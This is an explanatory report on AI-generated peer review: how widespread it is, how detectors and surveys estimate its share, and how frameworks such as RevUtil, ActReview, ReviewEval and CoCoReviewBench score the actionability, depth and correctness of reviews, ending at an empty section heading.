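# The reliability of AI-generated peer review: usefulness to authors, depth and the risks of automating at scale

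## What is AI-generated peer review, and how common is it?

In peer review, other specialists assess a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it. Most of these reviewers are unpaid, and many are graduate students or junior academics. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) note in *More Versus Better* that *Nature* began to require outside review of every article only in 1973, and *The Lancet* followed in 1976.

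Since late 2022, language models have produced a growing share of peer reviews. A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. When someone gives it a paper and asks for a review, it returns a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and, on request, a score. An AI review is one whose criticisms a language model produced, whether or not a person submitted it. An AI-assisted review is the work of a person who used a model for part of the job, such as polishing the English. An AI reviewer is a model together with the prompts, tools and processing stages used to produce AI reviews.

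### How a paper gets reviewed

In computer science the main venues are conferences, which review full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. One of the largest is the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment run at ICML 2026, reports that the conference had 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs, 251 senior area chairs and four programme chairs. Main-track papers received nearly four reviews each on average. A reviewer reads the paper, writes comments, scores it (from one to six at ICML) and states how confident they are. The authors see the reviews and answer with a rebuttal, which may correct a misreading or report an extra experiment. After a discussion, the area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the paper's reviewing, weighs the reviews, rebuttal and discussion,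 writes a summary and recommends a decision. The programme chairs decide, with help from the senior area chairs. In 2026 ICML accepted 26.6% of its submissions.

Conference peer review follows a fixed schedule. The *Call for Papers* for AISTATS 2027, a conference on AI and statistics, allows three weeks for reviewing, from 15 October to 5 November 2026. Authors receive the reviews on 16 November, discussion runs from 23 November to 3 December, and decisions follow on 20 January. Many reviewers also have their own papers in the same round, since ICML requires qualified authors to review.

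Journals have no common deadline, and editors turn away far more papers before any reviewer sees them. At *Organization Science*, a management journal, a managing editor first checks for plagiarism and similar problems. A deputy editor decides whether the paper deserves a closer look and passes it to a senior editor in the relevant field. The senior editor either rejects it (a "desk rejection") or sends it to reviewers. The reviewers return written comments and a recommended decision, and the editor makes the final decision. Of the 4,715 manuscripts that Gartenberg and colleagues tabulate from the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, editors desk-rejected 48% and invited 10% to revise and resubmit.

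In both settings, a review is meant to advise the authors on what to fix and to inform whoever makes the decision. A comment can do one without the other. A request to define a symbol on page three helps the authors but doesn't affect the decision, while "not novel enough" beside a low score may get a paper rejected without helping the authors improve it.

Human review is a noisy basis for decisions. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, sent a sample of submissions through two separate committees. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If a conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, a committee choosing at random would reject three quarters of the papers another committee accepted, so the real committees were about two thirds of the way from perfect agreement to chance. *Stop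 Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2021 experiment as evidence that a paper's fate depends a lot on who happens to review it. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) lists low agreement among the well-known faults of human review, along with missed errors, delays and unhelpful feedback. The NeurIPS experiments measured consistency, not correctness, since two committees can agree on a bad paper. Still, any fair test of an AI reviewer has to compare it with actual human review rather than with an ideal referee.

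### Four uses of language models

Much of the public argument is about reviewers who use a language model privately, which they do in very different ways. IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* surveyed reviewers in the physical sciences, 113 of whom had used AI tools for reviewing (respondents could tick several answers). Of these, 73 had used one to improve the flow and grammar of a finished review, 46 to digest or summarise the paper, and 30 for translation. Fifteen had turned a simple review or a list of points into a longer text. Six had uploaded a whole article and asked for a report, and six had done so with part of an article. Only these last two uses produce an AI review in the strict sense. Expanding a list of points is a borderline case, because the model may add criticisms that the reviewer never had in mind.

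An official AI review, by contrast, comes from the venue and is labeled as AI-generated. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one AI review in addition to its human reviews. AISTATS plans to release an AI review alongside the human ones for 2027.

A venue can also use a model to give reviewers feedback on their reviews. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) tried this in 2025 in a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews. Kim and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. With this approach, the criticism of the paper remains the reviewer's own, at least in principle.

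Finally, authors can obtain AI comments before they submit. In September 2026 ICLR gave its authors a week's access to Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on Gemini models. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) specify in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that the feedback goes privately to the authors and that reviewers and area chairs cannot see it. Because the tool doesn't inform the decision, authors can ignore its bad suggestions more safely than those of a reviewer who is about to score their paper.

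### The pressure to automate

Submissions have grown much faster than the supply of experienced reviewers. ICML received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, nearly four times as many. Over the same period, submissions to CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, rose from 3,182 to 6,730. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI's 2026 conference received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the year before, and that its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people. A committee that triples in a year may not keep its average level of expertise, however, and Baumann and colleagues describe qualified reviewers as increasingly hard to find.

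ICLR may have had the steepest rise in submissions. It had 19,490 papers under review for 2026 and, unofficially, about 60,000 submissions for 2027. The 2027 figure deserves caution because it is second-hand. Hiemstra (2026), a researcher, relayed it on Mastodon from another researcher's post. If it is roughly right, submissions grew even though the ICLR organisers had introduced limits of 20 papers per author and one paper for anyone who had never published at a major AI conference.

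Journals face the same pressure on a smaller scale. *Organization Science* received 42% more submissions in the two years to November 2025 than in the two years before. Since 2021 it has increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its senior editors from roughly 30 to 60. Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the rise in submissions to manuscripts with AI-generated writing. Submissions with little or no AI writing fell over the same period, so some authors who used AI would presumably have submitted anyway. Even so, language models appear to be adding to the workload that makes automated reviewing attractive.

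### How many reviews come from a model?

Reviewers seldom disclose how they wrote a review, so estimates of AI use come from surveys or from detectors, programs that classify text as human-written or machine-written.

The most widely quoted count comes from ICLR 2026, whose reviews are public. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran them through a detector built by the company Pangram, which sorts texts into five grades: fully human-written, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated. The detector graded 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. As a control, Emi ran the same detector on reviews from 2022. It graded none as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited. Pangram measured these error rates itself. They indicate that the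 detector rarely mistakes older human prose for AI text, but they don't show how well it distinguishes reviews composed by a model from reviews composed by a person and then reworded by a model, which detectors often confuse.

Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on human reviews from 2021 and an equal number that they generated with a DeepSeek model, then applied it unchanged to samples from later years. At ICLR, the share classed as AI-generated went from 0.1% in 2022 to zero in 2023, 7% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. At the journal *Nature Communications*, it was below 2% until 2024 and reached 12% in 2025 (50 of 406 reviews). The very low figures for 2022 and 2023 suggest that the detector raises few false alarms, since these would have appeared in those years too. Training on the output of a single model is a weakness, and Shen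 and Wang expect their method to miss many reviews that people wrote and a model polished. Their 20% for ICLR 2025 and Emi's 21% for ICLR 2026 are weak evidence that growth has stopped, because the two detectors differ in what they count as AI-generated.

Counts rise sharply when they include partial use. At *Organization Science*, over 30% of recent reviews contain some degree of AI writing by Pangram's measure, and reviews scoring between 30% and 70% AI are the fastest-growing group. At ICML 2026, some reviewers were barred from using language models, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of these reviews through Pangram, which classified only 52.2% as human-written for papers under the ban and 37.0% for papers that allowed limited use. The remainder includes mixed texts as well as fully generated ones, so it is not comparable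 with the 21% at ICLR.

Surveys count the people who use AI rather than the texts written with it. Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* in 2026 that more than half of researchers had used AI tools while reviewing. The finding evidently comes from a survey of 1,645 researchers by the publisher Frontiers in May and June 2025. *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) puts the share of reviewers at 53%. A companion article from Frontiers, *AI in peer review* (2025), describes them as reviewers who "have tried" AI, which could mean a single use. Most used it for surface tasks such as drafting or polishing reports and summarising sections, and only about 19% used it to examine methods, statistics or the logic of an argument. IOP Publishing found a lower rate in the physical sciences, 32% of 348 respondents. In a survey after ICML 2026, 22.5% of responding reviewers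 who were banned from using a model said they had used one, as did 91.5% of those allowed limited use. The 22.5% figure is probably an underestimate, because people have reason to hide rule-breaking even in an anonymous survey.

Older estimates still circulate but are now only of historical interest. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews and 16.9% at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They found no significant sign of it in the *Nature* family of journals. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) lists another early estimate, that at least 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted. UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?* cites a figure of 12% from a 2024 global survey by the publisher Wiley.

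### Measuring what a review contains

Knowing that a model wrote a review settles nothing about its quality. Researchers who study quality borrow a few measures from computer science.

Recall is the share of a paper's real problems that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's criticisms that are sound. Suppose a paper has ten real problems, and a reviewer makes eight criticisms, of which six each identify a different real problem. Recall is then 60% and precision 75%. A reviewer can raise recall by complaining about everything, at the expense of precision, so researchers often combine the two in a single number called F1:

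F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is about 67%. F1 is always closer to the lower of precision and recall when they differ, so a reviewer needs to do well on both to get a high score. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a full list of a paper's real problems, which nobody has for an ordinary paper.

Someone also has to judge whether each criticism is sound. Specialists are slow and expensive, so many studies use a model judge, a language model that scores reviews in place of a human rater. This makes large studies affordable, but one model may fail to notice what another has missed.

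Researchers compare reviews using embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space, and texts with similar content and wording get similar directions. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two directions are the same and falls as they diverge. These values are hard to interpret without a baseline. In a sample of 60 ICLR papers, Baumann and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.81 between the conference's own reviews of the same paper and 0.47 between its reviews of different papers. Embeddings reflect phrasing as well as substance, so two reviews can score as similar partly because they share a style.

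## What makes a review comment useful to authors?

A criticism can be correct and still be useless to authors. A reviewer who writes that "the analysis is poor" may be right, but the authors can't tell which analysis is meant, what is wrong with it or how to fix it. Researchers who study review text have therefore split usefulness into properties that people can score separately. Nearly all of their data come from machine-learning and language-processing conferences.

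### From yes or no to a five-point scale

Choudhary, Modani and Maurya (2022), in *ReAct*, took 1,250 sentences from reviews of ICLR 2018 submissions. Five crowd workers read each sentence, decided whether it called for action by the authors, and gave it a type, such as question, suggestion or shortcoming. All five agreed about actionability on roughly half of the sentences. Overall agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

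One sentence counted as actionable suggested that the paper would be more readable if the results were more self-contained. The paper's authors would know that something should change but would have to guess what. A yes-or-no label treats that sentence the same as a request for a specific experiment.

Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, also started with yes-or-no labels, found them too crude and moved to a scale from 1 to 5. Their dataset, RevUtil, covers whole comments instead of sentences. Each comment is one point from a review's weaknesses section, sometimes several sentences long, and gets a score for each of four properties.

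Actionability is how much practical guidance a comment gives the authors. It depends on whether the comment states an action or only implies it, and on whether the authors would know how to carry it out. Knowing how matters more, because authors can often infer an unstated request but can't supply missing detail. A comment that only names two relevant baselines (existing methods to compare against) therefore scores 4, while "You should address the lack of technical novelty in this paper" scores 3.

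Grounding is how easily authors can find the part of the paper a comment is about, and how clearly the comment identifies the problem there. A section number helps but isn't essential, since a comment may discuss something that occurs in only one place.

To rate verifiability, annotators first decide whether a comment contains a claim, which can be an opinion, a judgement or a request for a change. If it does, they score how well the reviewer supports it with reasoning, common knowledge in the field or references. Comments that only state facts or ask for clarification get a separate "no claim" label. A high score means that the authors can check the argument, not that anyone has checked it.

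Helpfulness is the annotator's overall impression of a comment's value, with the other three properties in mind. There is no formula for combining them. For those three, the scales of Sadallah and colleagues come down to this:

| Score | Actionability | Grounding | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authors don't know what to do | No identifiable part of the paper | Claim without support |
| 2 | Action implied and vague | Location uncertain, problem unclear | Weak or vague support |
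| 3 | Action stated but vague | Location uncertain, problem clear | Partial support, key elements missing |
| 4 | Action implied but concrete | Location clear, problem unclear | Good support with minor gaps |
| 5 | Action stated and concrete | Location and problem both clear | Thorough support |

### How far people agree on usefulness

The paper's main author and two recruits scored each of the 1,430 comments in the human-labelled part of RevUtil. The recruits were the best performers among 48 people the team had tested against its own reference labels. Agreement among the three, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.61 for actionability, 0.51 for helpfulness, 0.50 for verifiability and 0.44 for grounding. Ordinary reviewers would probably agree less, since the team picked the recruits for applying the scale as its designers did.

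Some of the disagreement looks unavoidable. Two annotators scored the comment "The architecture used for the experiments is not clearly explained" high on actionability, and the third scored it low. An experienced author might know at once what to add, while a first-year student might not. Annotators also disagreed on whether authors could tell which part of the paper a comment such as "The method is only tested on two datasets" refers to.

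Because human labels are expensive, Sadallah and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o score another 10,000 comments and used them to train a small open model as a judge. Where at least two annotators had given the same score, the judge's agreement with them on actionability was 0.55, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Other researchers have since adopted this RevUtil judge. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) uses its actionability and grounding scores to compare reviews across venues and years. *ProReviewer* (2026) adds a score for technical depth and pools the judge with two general-purpose models. However, the training labels have a known bias towards low actionability scores. In 90% of the large disagreements over actionability that Sadallah and colleagues sampled, GPT-4o had scored the comment lower than people did, typically because it treated a reviewer's question as too vague to act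 on.

The team also compared one human review and one GPT-4 review for each of 20 papers. The trained judge scored the human comments higher on actionability (2.34 against 1.89), grounding (2.92 against 2.43) and verifiability (2.14 against 1.66), and all three differences were statistically significant. It scored GPT-4's comments slightly higher on helpfulness (2.96 against 2.81), but that difference could be chance. The paper's first author rated the same comments and scored the human ones higher on all four properties, but none of those differences was significant.

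This is limited evidence about AI reviewers today, since it covers 47 comments from a model released in 2023. The human scores are more informative. Even by the more generous human rating, reviewers' comments averaged only 3.15 for actionability, so an AI reviewer doesn't have to write exemplary comments to match them.

### Improving one comment

Suppose that a paper describes a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays with 94% accuracy, and a reviewer writes:

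> Clarify the method.

On the RevUtil scales this would get about 3 for actionability, because it states an action but not how to carry it out. It would get 2 at most for grounding and 1 for verifiability. The authors might rewrite four pages and never touch the sentence that troubled the reviewer. Better grounding would prevent that:

> Section 3.2 does not make clear how you removed poor-quality images.

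Now the authors know which paragraph to reread and which colleague to ask. They still can't tell whether the reviewer wants an extra sentence or suspects that the result is wrong. A reason makes the comment verifiable:

> Section 3.2 does not make clear how you removed poor-quality images. Hospitals often X-ray the sickest patients in bed, which gives worse pictures. If you removed many of those, 94% may overstate how well the program would work in practice.

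With the reason in front of them, the authors can judge how serious the problem is. They can also dispute it, for instance by showing that they removed images of sick and healthy patients at the same rate. What remains is to make the comment fully actionable by adding a request:

> Please state the rule for removing images, report how many you removed from patients with and without pneumonia, and give the accuracy with those images put back.

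The authors now have three tasks, and the reviewer can later check whether they did them. The properties overlap somewhat, since naming Section 3.2 had already made the necessary action easier to guess. Writing the final version also takes more knowledge, because the reviewer has to know how hospitals take X-rays.

Researchers divide usefulness in different ways. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, has a model rate each comment from 0 to 2 on actionability, specificity, justification, solution and tone, then adds the ratings and divides by ten. Sadallah and colleagues had tried labelling politeness but dropped it because nearly all the comments were polite enough. Since *PRISM* scores "solution" separately, a comment from a reviewer who sees that a proof fails but doesn't know how to fix it can lose up to a fifth of the available marks, even though it may be the most important comment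 in the review.

### Why a precise instruction may be a bad one

If an appendix to the X-ray paper already gave the rule and reported that the authors removed only 12 of 40,000 images, the reviewer's final comment would rest on a misreading. It would still name a section, give a reason and list the jobs, so its scores would hardly change. RevUtil can't catch this kind of error because it scores the comment without the paper, so a high score means that the comment would be useful if it were true. Sadallah and colleagues tried giving GPT-4o the full paper for 100 comments, but this brought its scores closer to the human ones only on verifiability.

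Trivial comments can also score well. For example, "In Table 4, change 'X-Ray' to 'X-ray'" is concrete and well grounded. The RevUtil team filtered out comments that only corrected typos, but this filter would not remove a request for another comparison that couldn't change the paper's conclusion.

*GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measures separately whether authors agree with a comment and whether they would act on it. Thirteen authors, mostly PhD students, judged AI comments on their own papers. They considered 72.3% of the 65 comments by Google's Gemini-3-flash valid and 56.9% actionable. A common fault was asking for something the paper already contained. Authors rejected between 4.6% and 24.2% of AI comments for this reason, depending on the model, compared with 1.3% of human reviewers' comments.

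Some of that gap may reflect a difference in candour. The figure for human reviews comes from public rebuttals at ICLR, where authors were answering people with power over their scores, whereas the 13 authors had nothing to lose by telling researchers that a model had missed something. Authors are also not neutral judges of criticism of their own work, which is one reason to have outside specialists rate its correctness and significance.

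### ActReview: diagnosis first, then repair

*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) presents an AI reviewer that separates identifying a problem from suggesting how to fix it. The system is given a paper and one of 17 types of weakness, such as an unclear method description or missing comparisons. It first writes a diagnosis, which describes what is wrong but not how to fix it. If the paper doesn't have that weakness, the correct output is "None". For each diagnosis, the system then writes a suggestion that covers what to revise, where and how to revise it, and the expected result.

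One of their examples is a real counterpart to "clarify the method". A paper on explaining image classifiers' decisions relied on a "twin-system" that it never properly described. The diagnosis was that readers couldn't understand or reproduce the approach without consulting earlier work. The suggestion was to add a self-contained description (what) in its own subsection or an appendix (where). The description should explain the system's components and how they compare regions of an image, with a diagram (how), so that readers no longer need the earlier papers (result).

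Reviewers seldom write all of this down, so the team used the authors' rebuttals to fill in what was missing. It collected public discussions of 15,819 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and EMNLP between 2021 and 2023. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, split the reviews into single criticisms and matched each with the passage of the rebuttal that answered it, which produced about 40,000 pairs. The model then rewrote each pair as a diagnosis with suggestions, as though the reviewer had written them before seeing any reply. For example, one reviewer complained that a paper didn't justify using two components together, and the authors replied with an explanation and pointers to experiments. In the rewritten version, the reviewer asks for a test of each component alone and of both combined. Human auditors checked 500 of the rewrites and found 84.8% acceptable. The most common fault was a suggestion that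 the authors' reply didn't clearly support.

The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate 90% of the rewritten examples. In the second, it produced eight answers to each prompt from the remaining 10%, GPT-5.4 scored them against a checklist written for that case, and training made the high-scoring answers more likely. For a paper on 3D shapes, an answer had to request an experiment that varied properties such as curvature, whereas a general checklist would have rewarded any request for more experiments. The score for suggestions rose from 62.8 before the second stage to 73.4 with case-specific checklists, but was only 61.0 when the team used one checklist for all cases.

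To build the benchmark, pairs of annotators examined 2,000 criticisms with their replies, and a third person settled disagreements. They kept 1,000 in which the reply addressed the criticism with a concrete change and the reviewer hadn't later indicated that the problem remained. On 200 of these cases, annotators compared ActReview's output with other systems' output without knowing which was which. In the figures that follow, a tie counts as half a win, so 50% means the two systems did equally well.

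ActReview's suggestions won 77% of actionability comparisons with DeepReviewer (an earlier specialised system), 64% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 56% with GPT-5.1 (an older relative of GPT-5.4). Instructing GPT-5.1 to use the same what-where-how format didn't close the gap, so the format alone doesn't explain ActReview's advantage. The two models were level on technical accuracy, at 51% for suggestions and 50% for diagnoses. This is respectable for a much smaller model, but it means that training improved the actionability of ActReview's advice more than its technical accuracy.

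In a separate test for technical errors, reviewers who hadn't seen any existing reviews or rebuttals identified 175 weaknesses in 50 papers from 2025 and 2026, and each system wrote a comment on each weakness. Annotators found a technical error in 28% of ActReview's comments and a severe one in 6%. The rates for GPT-5.1 with the same format were 29% and 7%. ActReview scored much higher on whether its suggestions would resolve the problem, with 1.70 out of 2 against 1.23. In another sample of 100 cases, 10% of ActReview's actionable suggestions were technically invalid, compared with 18% for GPT-5.1 without the format. An author who follows an invalid suggestion loses more time than one who ignores a vague comment.

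Ma and colleagues also asked the systems about weaknesses that the papers apparently didn't have. Across 360 such requests, ActReview produced a criticism anyway in 21.7% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 68.6% and DeepReviewer in 87.8%. GPT-5.4 had decided which weaknesses were absent, and a human check confirmed its decision in 27 of 29 cases. Authors who ask a chatbot what is wrong with their experiments are likely to get a criticism whether or not anything is wrong.

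### Did the authors' reply contain the right remedy?

ActReview's training treats what authors did about a criticism as a guide to what the reviewer should have asked for. This is reasonable because authors know their own work, and a rebuttal that reports a finished experiment shows that the experiment was possible. Ma and colleagues claim only that a reply shows one plausible remedy among several. The test on papers from 2025 and 2026 also supports their approach, because ActReview scored well even though the test's standards for a sufficient fix didn't come from rebuttals.

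But authors write rebuttals to get their papers accepted, and they usually have days or weeks to write them. Mun and colleagues, who also train on author replies, warn that time limits, community norms and incentives shape these replies. An author may run an unnecessary experiment to placate a reviewer, or promise a clarification where the paper needs a new analysis.

The risk is easier to see in *RbtAct* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system by an overlapping team. *RbtAct* matched 75,542 review comments from ICLR 2024 with the authors' replies and ranked the replies from "concrete revision performed" down to "deflect or reframe". When two comments on the same aspect of a paper drew different reactions, training favoured the one that had led to more revision. Suppose one reviewer asks for another dataset and a second objects that the experiment can't test the hypothesis. The authors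 can add the dataset in a week but can only argue with the objection, so training on that pair would teach the model to prefer the easier request.

ActReview doesn't rank comments in this way, but its benchmark has a similar gap because it includes only criticisms that a rebuttal could resolve. It leaves out disputes about novelty, deep conceptual disagreements and flaws that no revision can repair. These are often the reasons a paper deserves rejection, so a high score on the benchmark is better evidence that a system can help authors improve a paper than that it can judge whether the paper should be accepted.

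In the test on recent papers, 17% of the model's comments presented a particular revision as essential when others would have worked, compared with 6% for GPT-5.1 using the same format. Ma and colleagues suspect that the training encourages this.

Mun and colleagues checked whether ActReview copied poor remedies from authors' replies, using 50 cases where the reply had seemed incomplete or inadequate. ActReview's suggestion went further than the reply in 46% of cases and took a better route in 20%. In 28% it matched a reply that the annotators judged sufficient after all, and in 6% neither the criticism nor the paper supported it. In one case, a reviewer had questioned whether a method for classifying uncertain predictions was new or useful, and the authors had offered only to reword some sections and revise a figure. ActReview proposed comparing the method with a standard one and testing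 whether the new categories added any information. So the model isn't limited to the remedies authors chose, at least on a small set of cases that its developers selected. They suggest expert audits and checks of the revised papers as better evidence, since a rebuttal shows what the authors were willing to do but not whether it improved the paper.

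## How do evaluation frameworks score actionability and depth?

Researchers comparing AI reviewers across thousands of papers need a score for each whole review, and they can't ask every paper's authors for one. An evaluation framework is a fixed procedure for producing these scores, usually with a model judge doing most of the reading. A small choice in the scoring formula, such as where to set a threshold, can reverse the ranking of two reviews.

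### How ReviewEval works

In *ReviewEval*, Kirtani, Garg and colleagues (2025) proposed a framework with scores for resemblance to expert reviews, factual correctness, actionability, depth and adherence to the venue's guidelines. The formulas and results below come from the original February 2025 version, which the team later revised and published at EMNLP.

The framework measures resemblance by comparing an AI review with an expert review of the same paper in two ways. The first is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two reviews. The second is topic coverage, the share of the expert's topics that the AI review also covers. A model lists the topics in each review and rates how much each AI topic overlaps with each expert topic, from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong). An expert topic counts as covered if at least one AI topic scores 2 or more against it. An AI review that covers three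 of the expert's five topics therefore has a topic coverage of 0.6, regardless of any other topics it raises.

The framework assesses factual correctness by simulating a rebuttal. In one example, a reviewer writes that a paper should compare its method with existing ways of augmenting training data. A model turns this into a question (does the paper include such comparisons?) and splits it into smaller ones. For each, it searches the paper for relevant passages, reads the sections around them and writes an answer. It then combines the answers into a rebuttal, and a final step decides whether the rebuttal supports the criticism or reveals an error in it. This should catch requests for something the paper already contains. It is less suited to criticisms that depend on outside knowledge, such as whether a baseline is out of date, because the search covers only the paper.

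To score actionability, a model extracts a review's "insights", which are its criticisms, comments on methods and suggestions. Each insight gets three scores of 0 or 1, for whether it is specific, whether it is feasible for the paper, and whether it explains how to carry out the change.

Insight total = specificity + feasibility + implementation detail

An insight counts as actionable if its total is above zero, and the review's score is the percentage of insights that count. Kirtani and colleagues give "Clarify the introduction" as an example of unhelpful AI feedback, and contrast it with advice to reorganise the introduction so that it defines the problem before listing the contributions. But clarifying an introduction is feasible, so the vague comment gets 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 and counts as actionable, with the same effect on the review's score as a detailed instruction that gets 3.

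Two invented reviews with four insights each show how much this matters:

| | Insight totals | Share above zero | Average total ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review A, vague throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 33% |
| Review B, three detailed comments and one empty one | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 75% | 75% |

The published formula ranks Review A first. Averaging the totals or requiring at least 2 would put Review B first, and most authors would probably rank it first too.

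A review's depth score is the sum of five ratings from 0 to 3, divided by the maximum of 15. The ratings cover comparison with earlier literature, gaps in the paper's logic, scrutiny of its methods, interpretation of its results and assessment of its theoretical contribution. Suppose a review compares the paper thoroughly with earlier work (3), makes reasonable but shallow points about its logic (2) and methods (2), comments vaguely on the results (1) and ignores the theory (0). Its depth score is 8/15, or 0.53.

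The depth score partly measures breadth, because all five subjects count equally for every paper. A reviewer who proves that test data leaked into the training set, and writes about nothing else, might get 3 for logic and 3 for methods, for a depth of 0.40. A review with one meaningful but shallow remark on each subject would get 0.67, though most researchers would surely call the first review deeper.

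A model assesses adherence to guidelines by extracting criteria from the venue's instructions to reviewers and scoring the review on them. It scores matters of judgement, such as whether the feedback is clear, from 0 to 3, and formal requirements, such as using the right rating scale, as either 0 or 3.

### What ReviewEval found with 2024 models

The team tested ten AI reviewers on 16 NeurIPS 2024 submissions, 12 of them accepted. The reviewers used versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the results are outdated as a guide to what AI can do, but they are still informative about the metrics.

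The ten systems came from three designs. One was the reviewer from AI Scientist, a program by the company Sakana AI that tries to automate a whole research project. Another was MARG, in which several copies of a model read different sections and pool their comments. The third was the team's own reviewer, which writes its prompts from a venue's guidelines. The table gives the experts' scores and four of the ten systems:

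| Reviewer | Actionability | Depth | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| AI Scientist with GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| MARG with GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| MARG with GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| The team's reviewer with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

AI Scientist's lead over the experts on actionability could easily be due to chance, since it is only a third of the standard deviation between papers. MARG's lead on depth is about one standard deviation and more likely to be real. Every AI system scored lower than the experts on factual correctness, and the best reached only 0.78.

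Of the ten systems, the two with the highest actionability had the lowest factual correctness, and the two with the lowest actionability had the highest. The two least actionable systems both ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so this may be a quirk of one model. A more general explanation is that a specific criticism makes more claims than a vague one and so has more chances to be wrong.

The actionability and depth scores mostly measure how a review is written. A model can make a concrete suggestion, or write a paragraph on each of five subjects, without having understood the paper. The AI reviewers did worst on the factual test, the only one that directly checks whether the paper supports the criticism.

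The share of comments that are both actionable and correct would be a more useful measure. Kirtani and colleagues don't report it, but their averages allow a rough estimate if both percentages refer to the same comments. At most 60% of AI Scientist's comments could be both, because only 60% were correct. For the experts, the share would be at least 65%, because 75% and 90% of the same comments must overlap by that much. The experts would therefore have a larger share of usable comments, even though AI Scientist scored higher on actionability.

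### CoCoReviewBench and the gaps in human reviews

Scoring an AI review by its resemblance to human ones assumes that the human reviews are complete and correct. In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption on 3,900 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. They sorted the reviewers' points into 23 categories, such as writing, experiments and comparisons with other methods. On average, one reviewer covered 5.1 categories, and all the reviewers of a paper together covered 9.2. A similarity score would penalise an AI reviewer for making a sound point in one of the remaining categories, because no human point would match it.

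The benchmark handles these gaps by scoring an AI review in a category only if the human reviewers also commented there. To remove errors when authors reject a criticism or two reviewers contradict each other, the team used a model to classify which side the area chair's summary supports, then dropped the other side's opinion. Merging duplicates and removing apparent errors reduced the set from about 134,800 opinions to 108,600.

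By this method, 37% of human reviews contained at least one point on which the authors were right and the reviewer was wrong. That figure is uncertain because PhD students who checked the benchmark's decisions on 50 papers judged only 67% correct for disputes between reviewers and authors, compared with 81% for disputes between reviewers. For rejected papers, the share judged correct in reviewer-author disputes was 50%. An area chair who rejects a paper often writes a negative summary without settling each detail, so the students tended to side with the reviewer where the model had not.

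GPT-5-Mini then scores the AI review from 1 to 5 in each category. Grounding and verifiability mean much the same as in RevUtil, and clarity is about the writing. "Correctness" is agreement with the human opinions left after filtering. "Thoroughness", the closest equivalent to depth, is how fully the review covers those opinions. Actionability has no separate score. The design is fairer than plain similarity, but an AI reviewer still gets little credit for a correct point that no human made, even in a category that humans discussed.

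For a human baseline, the team held out one review of each paper and scored it against the others. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, which OpenAI has since replaced, beat that baseline on all five scales. It scored 3.91 for correctness, compared with 3.55 for the human reviews, and 3.01 for thoroughness, compared with 2.37. Thirteen of the 14 open models scored below humans on correctness, two of them by only 0.01, while ten scored above humans on clarity. The reviews by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B were 0.33 points clearer than human ones but 0.25 points less correct and 0.78 points less verifiable, so their prose was a misleading guide to their quality.

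The benchmark also separates breadth from depth, which ReviewEval's sum does not. GPT-5.2 covered 84% as many categories as all of a paper's human reviewers combined, compared with 56% for a single human reviewer. The 18 AI reviewers tested averaged 70%, so they typically raised more kinds of issue than one person did, but their thoroughness within a category was almost the same as humans' (0.04 points higher).

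### ScholarPeer and side-by-side scoring

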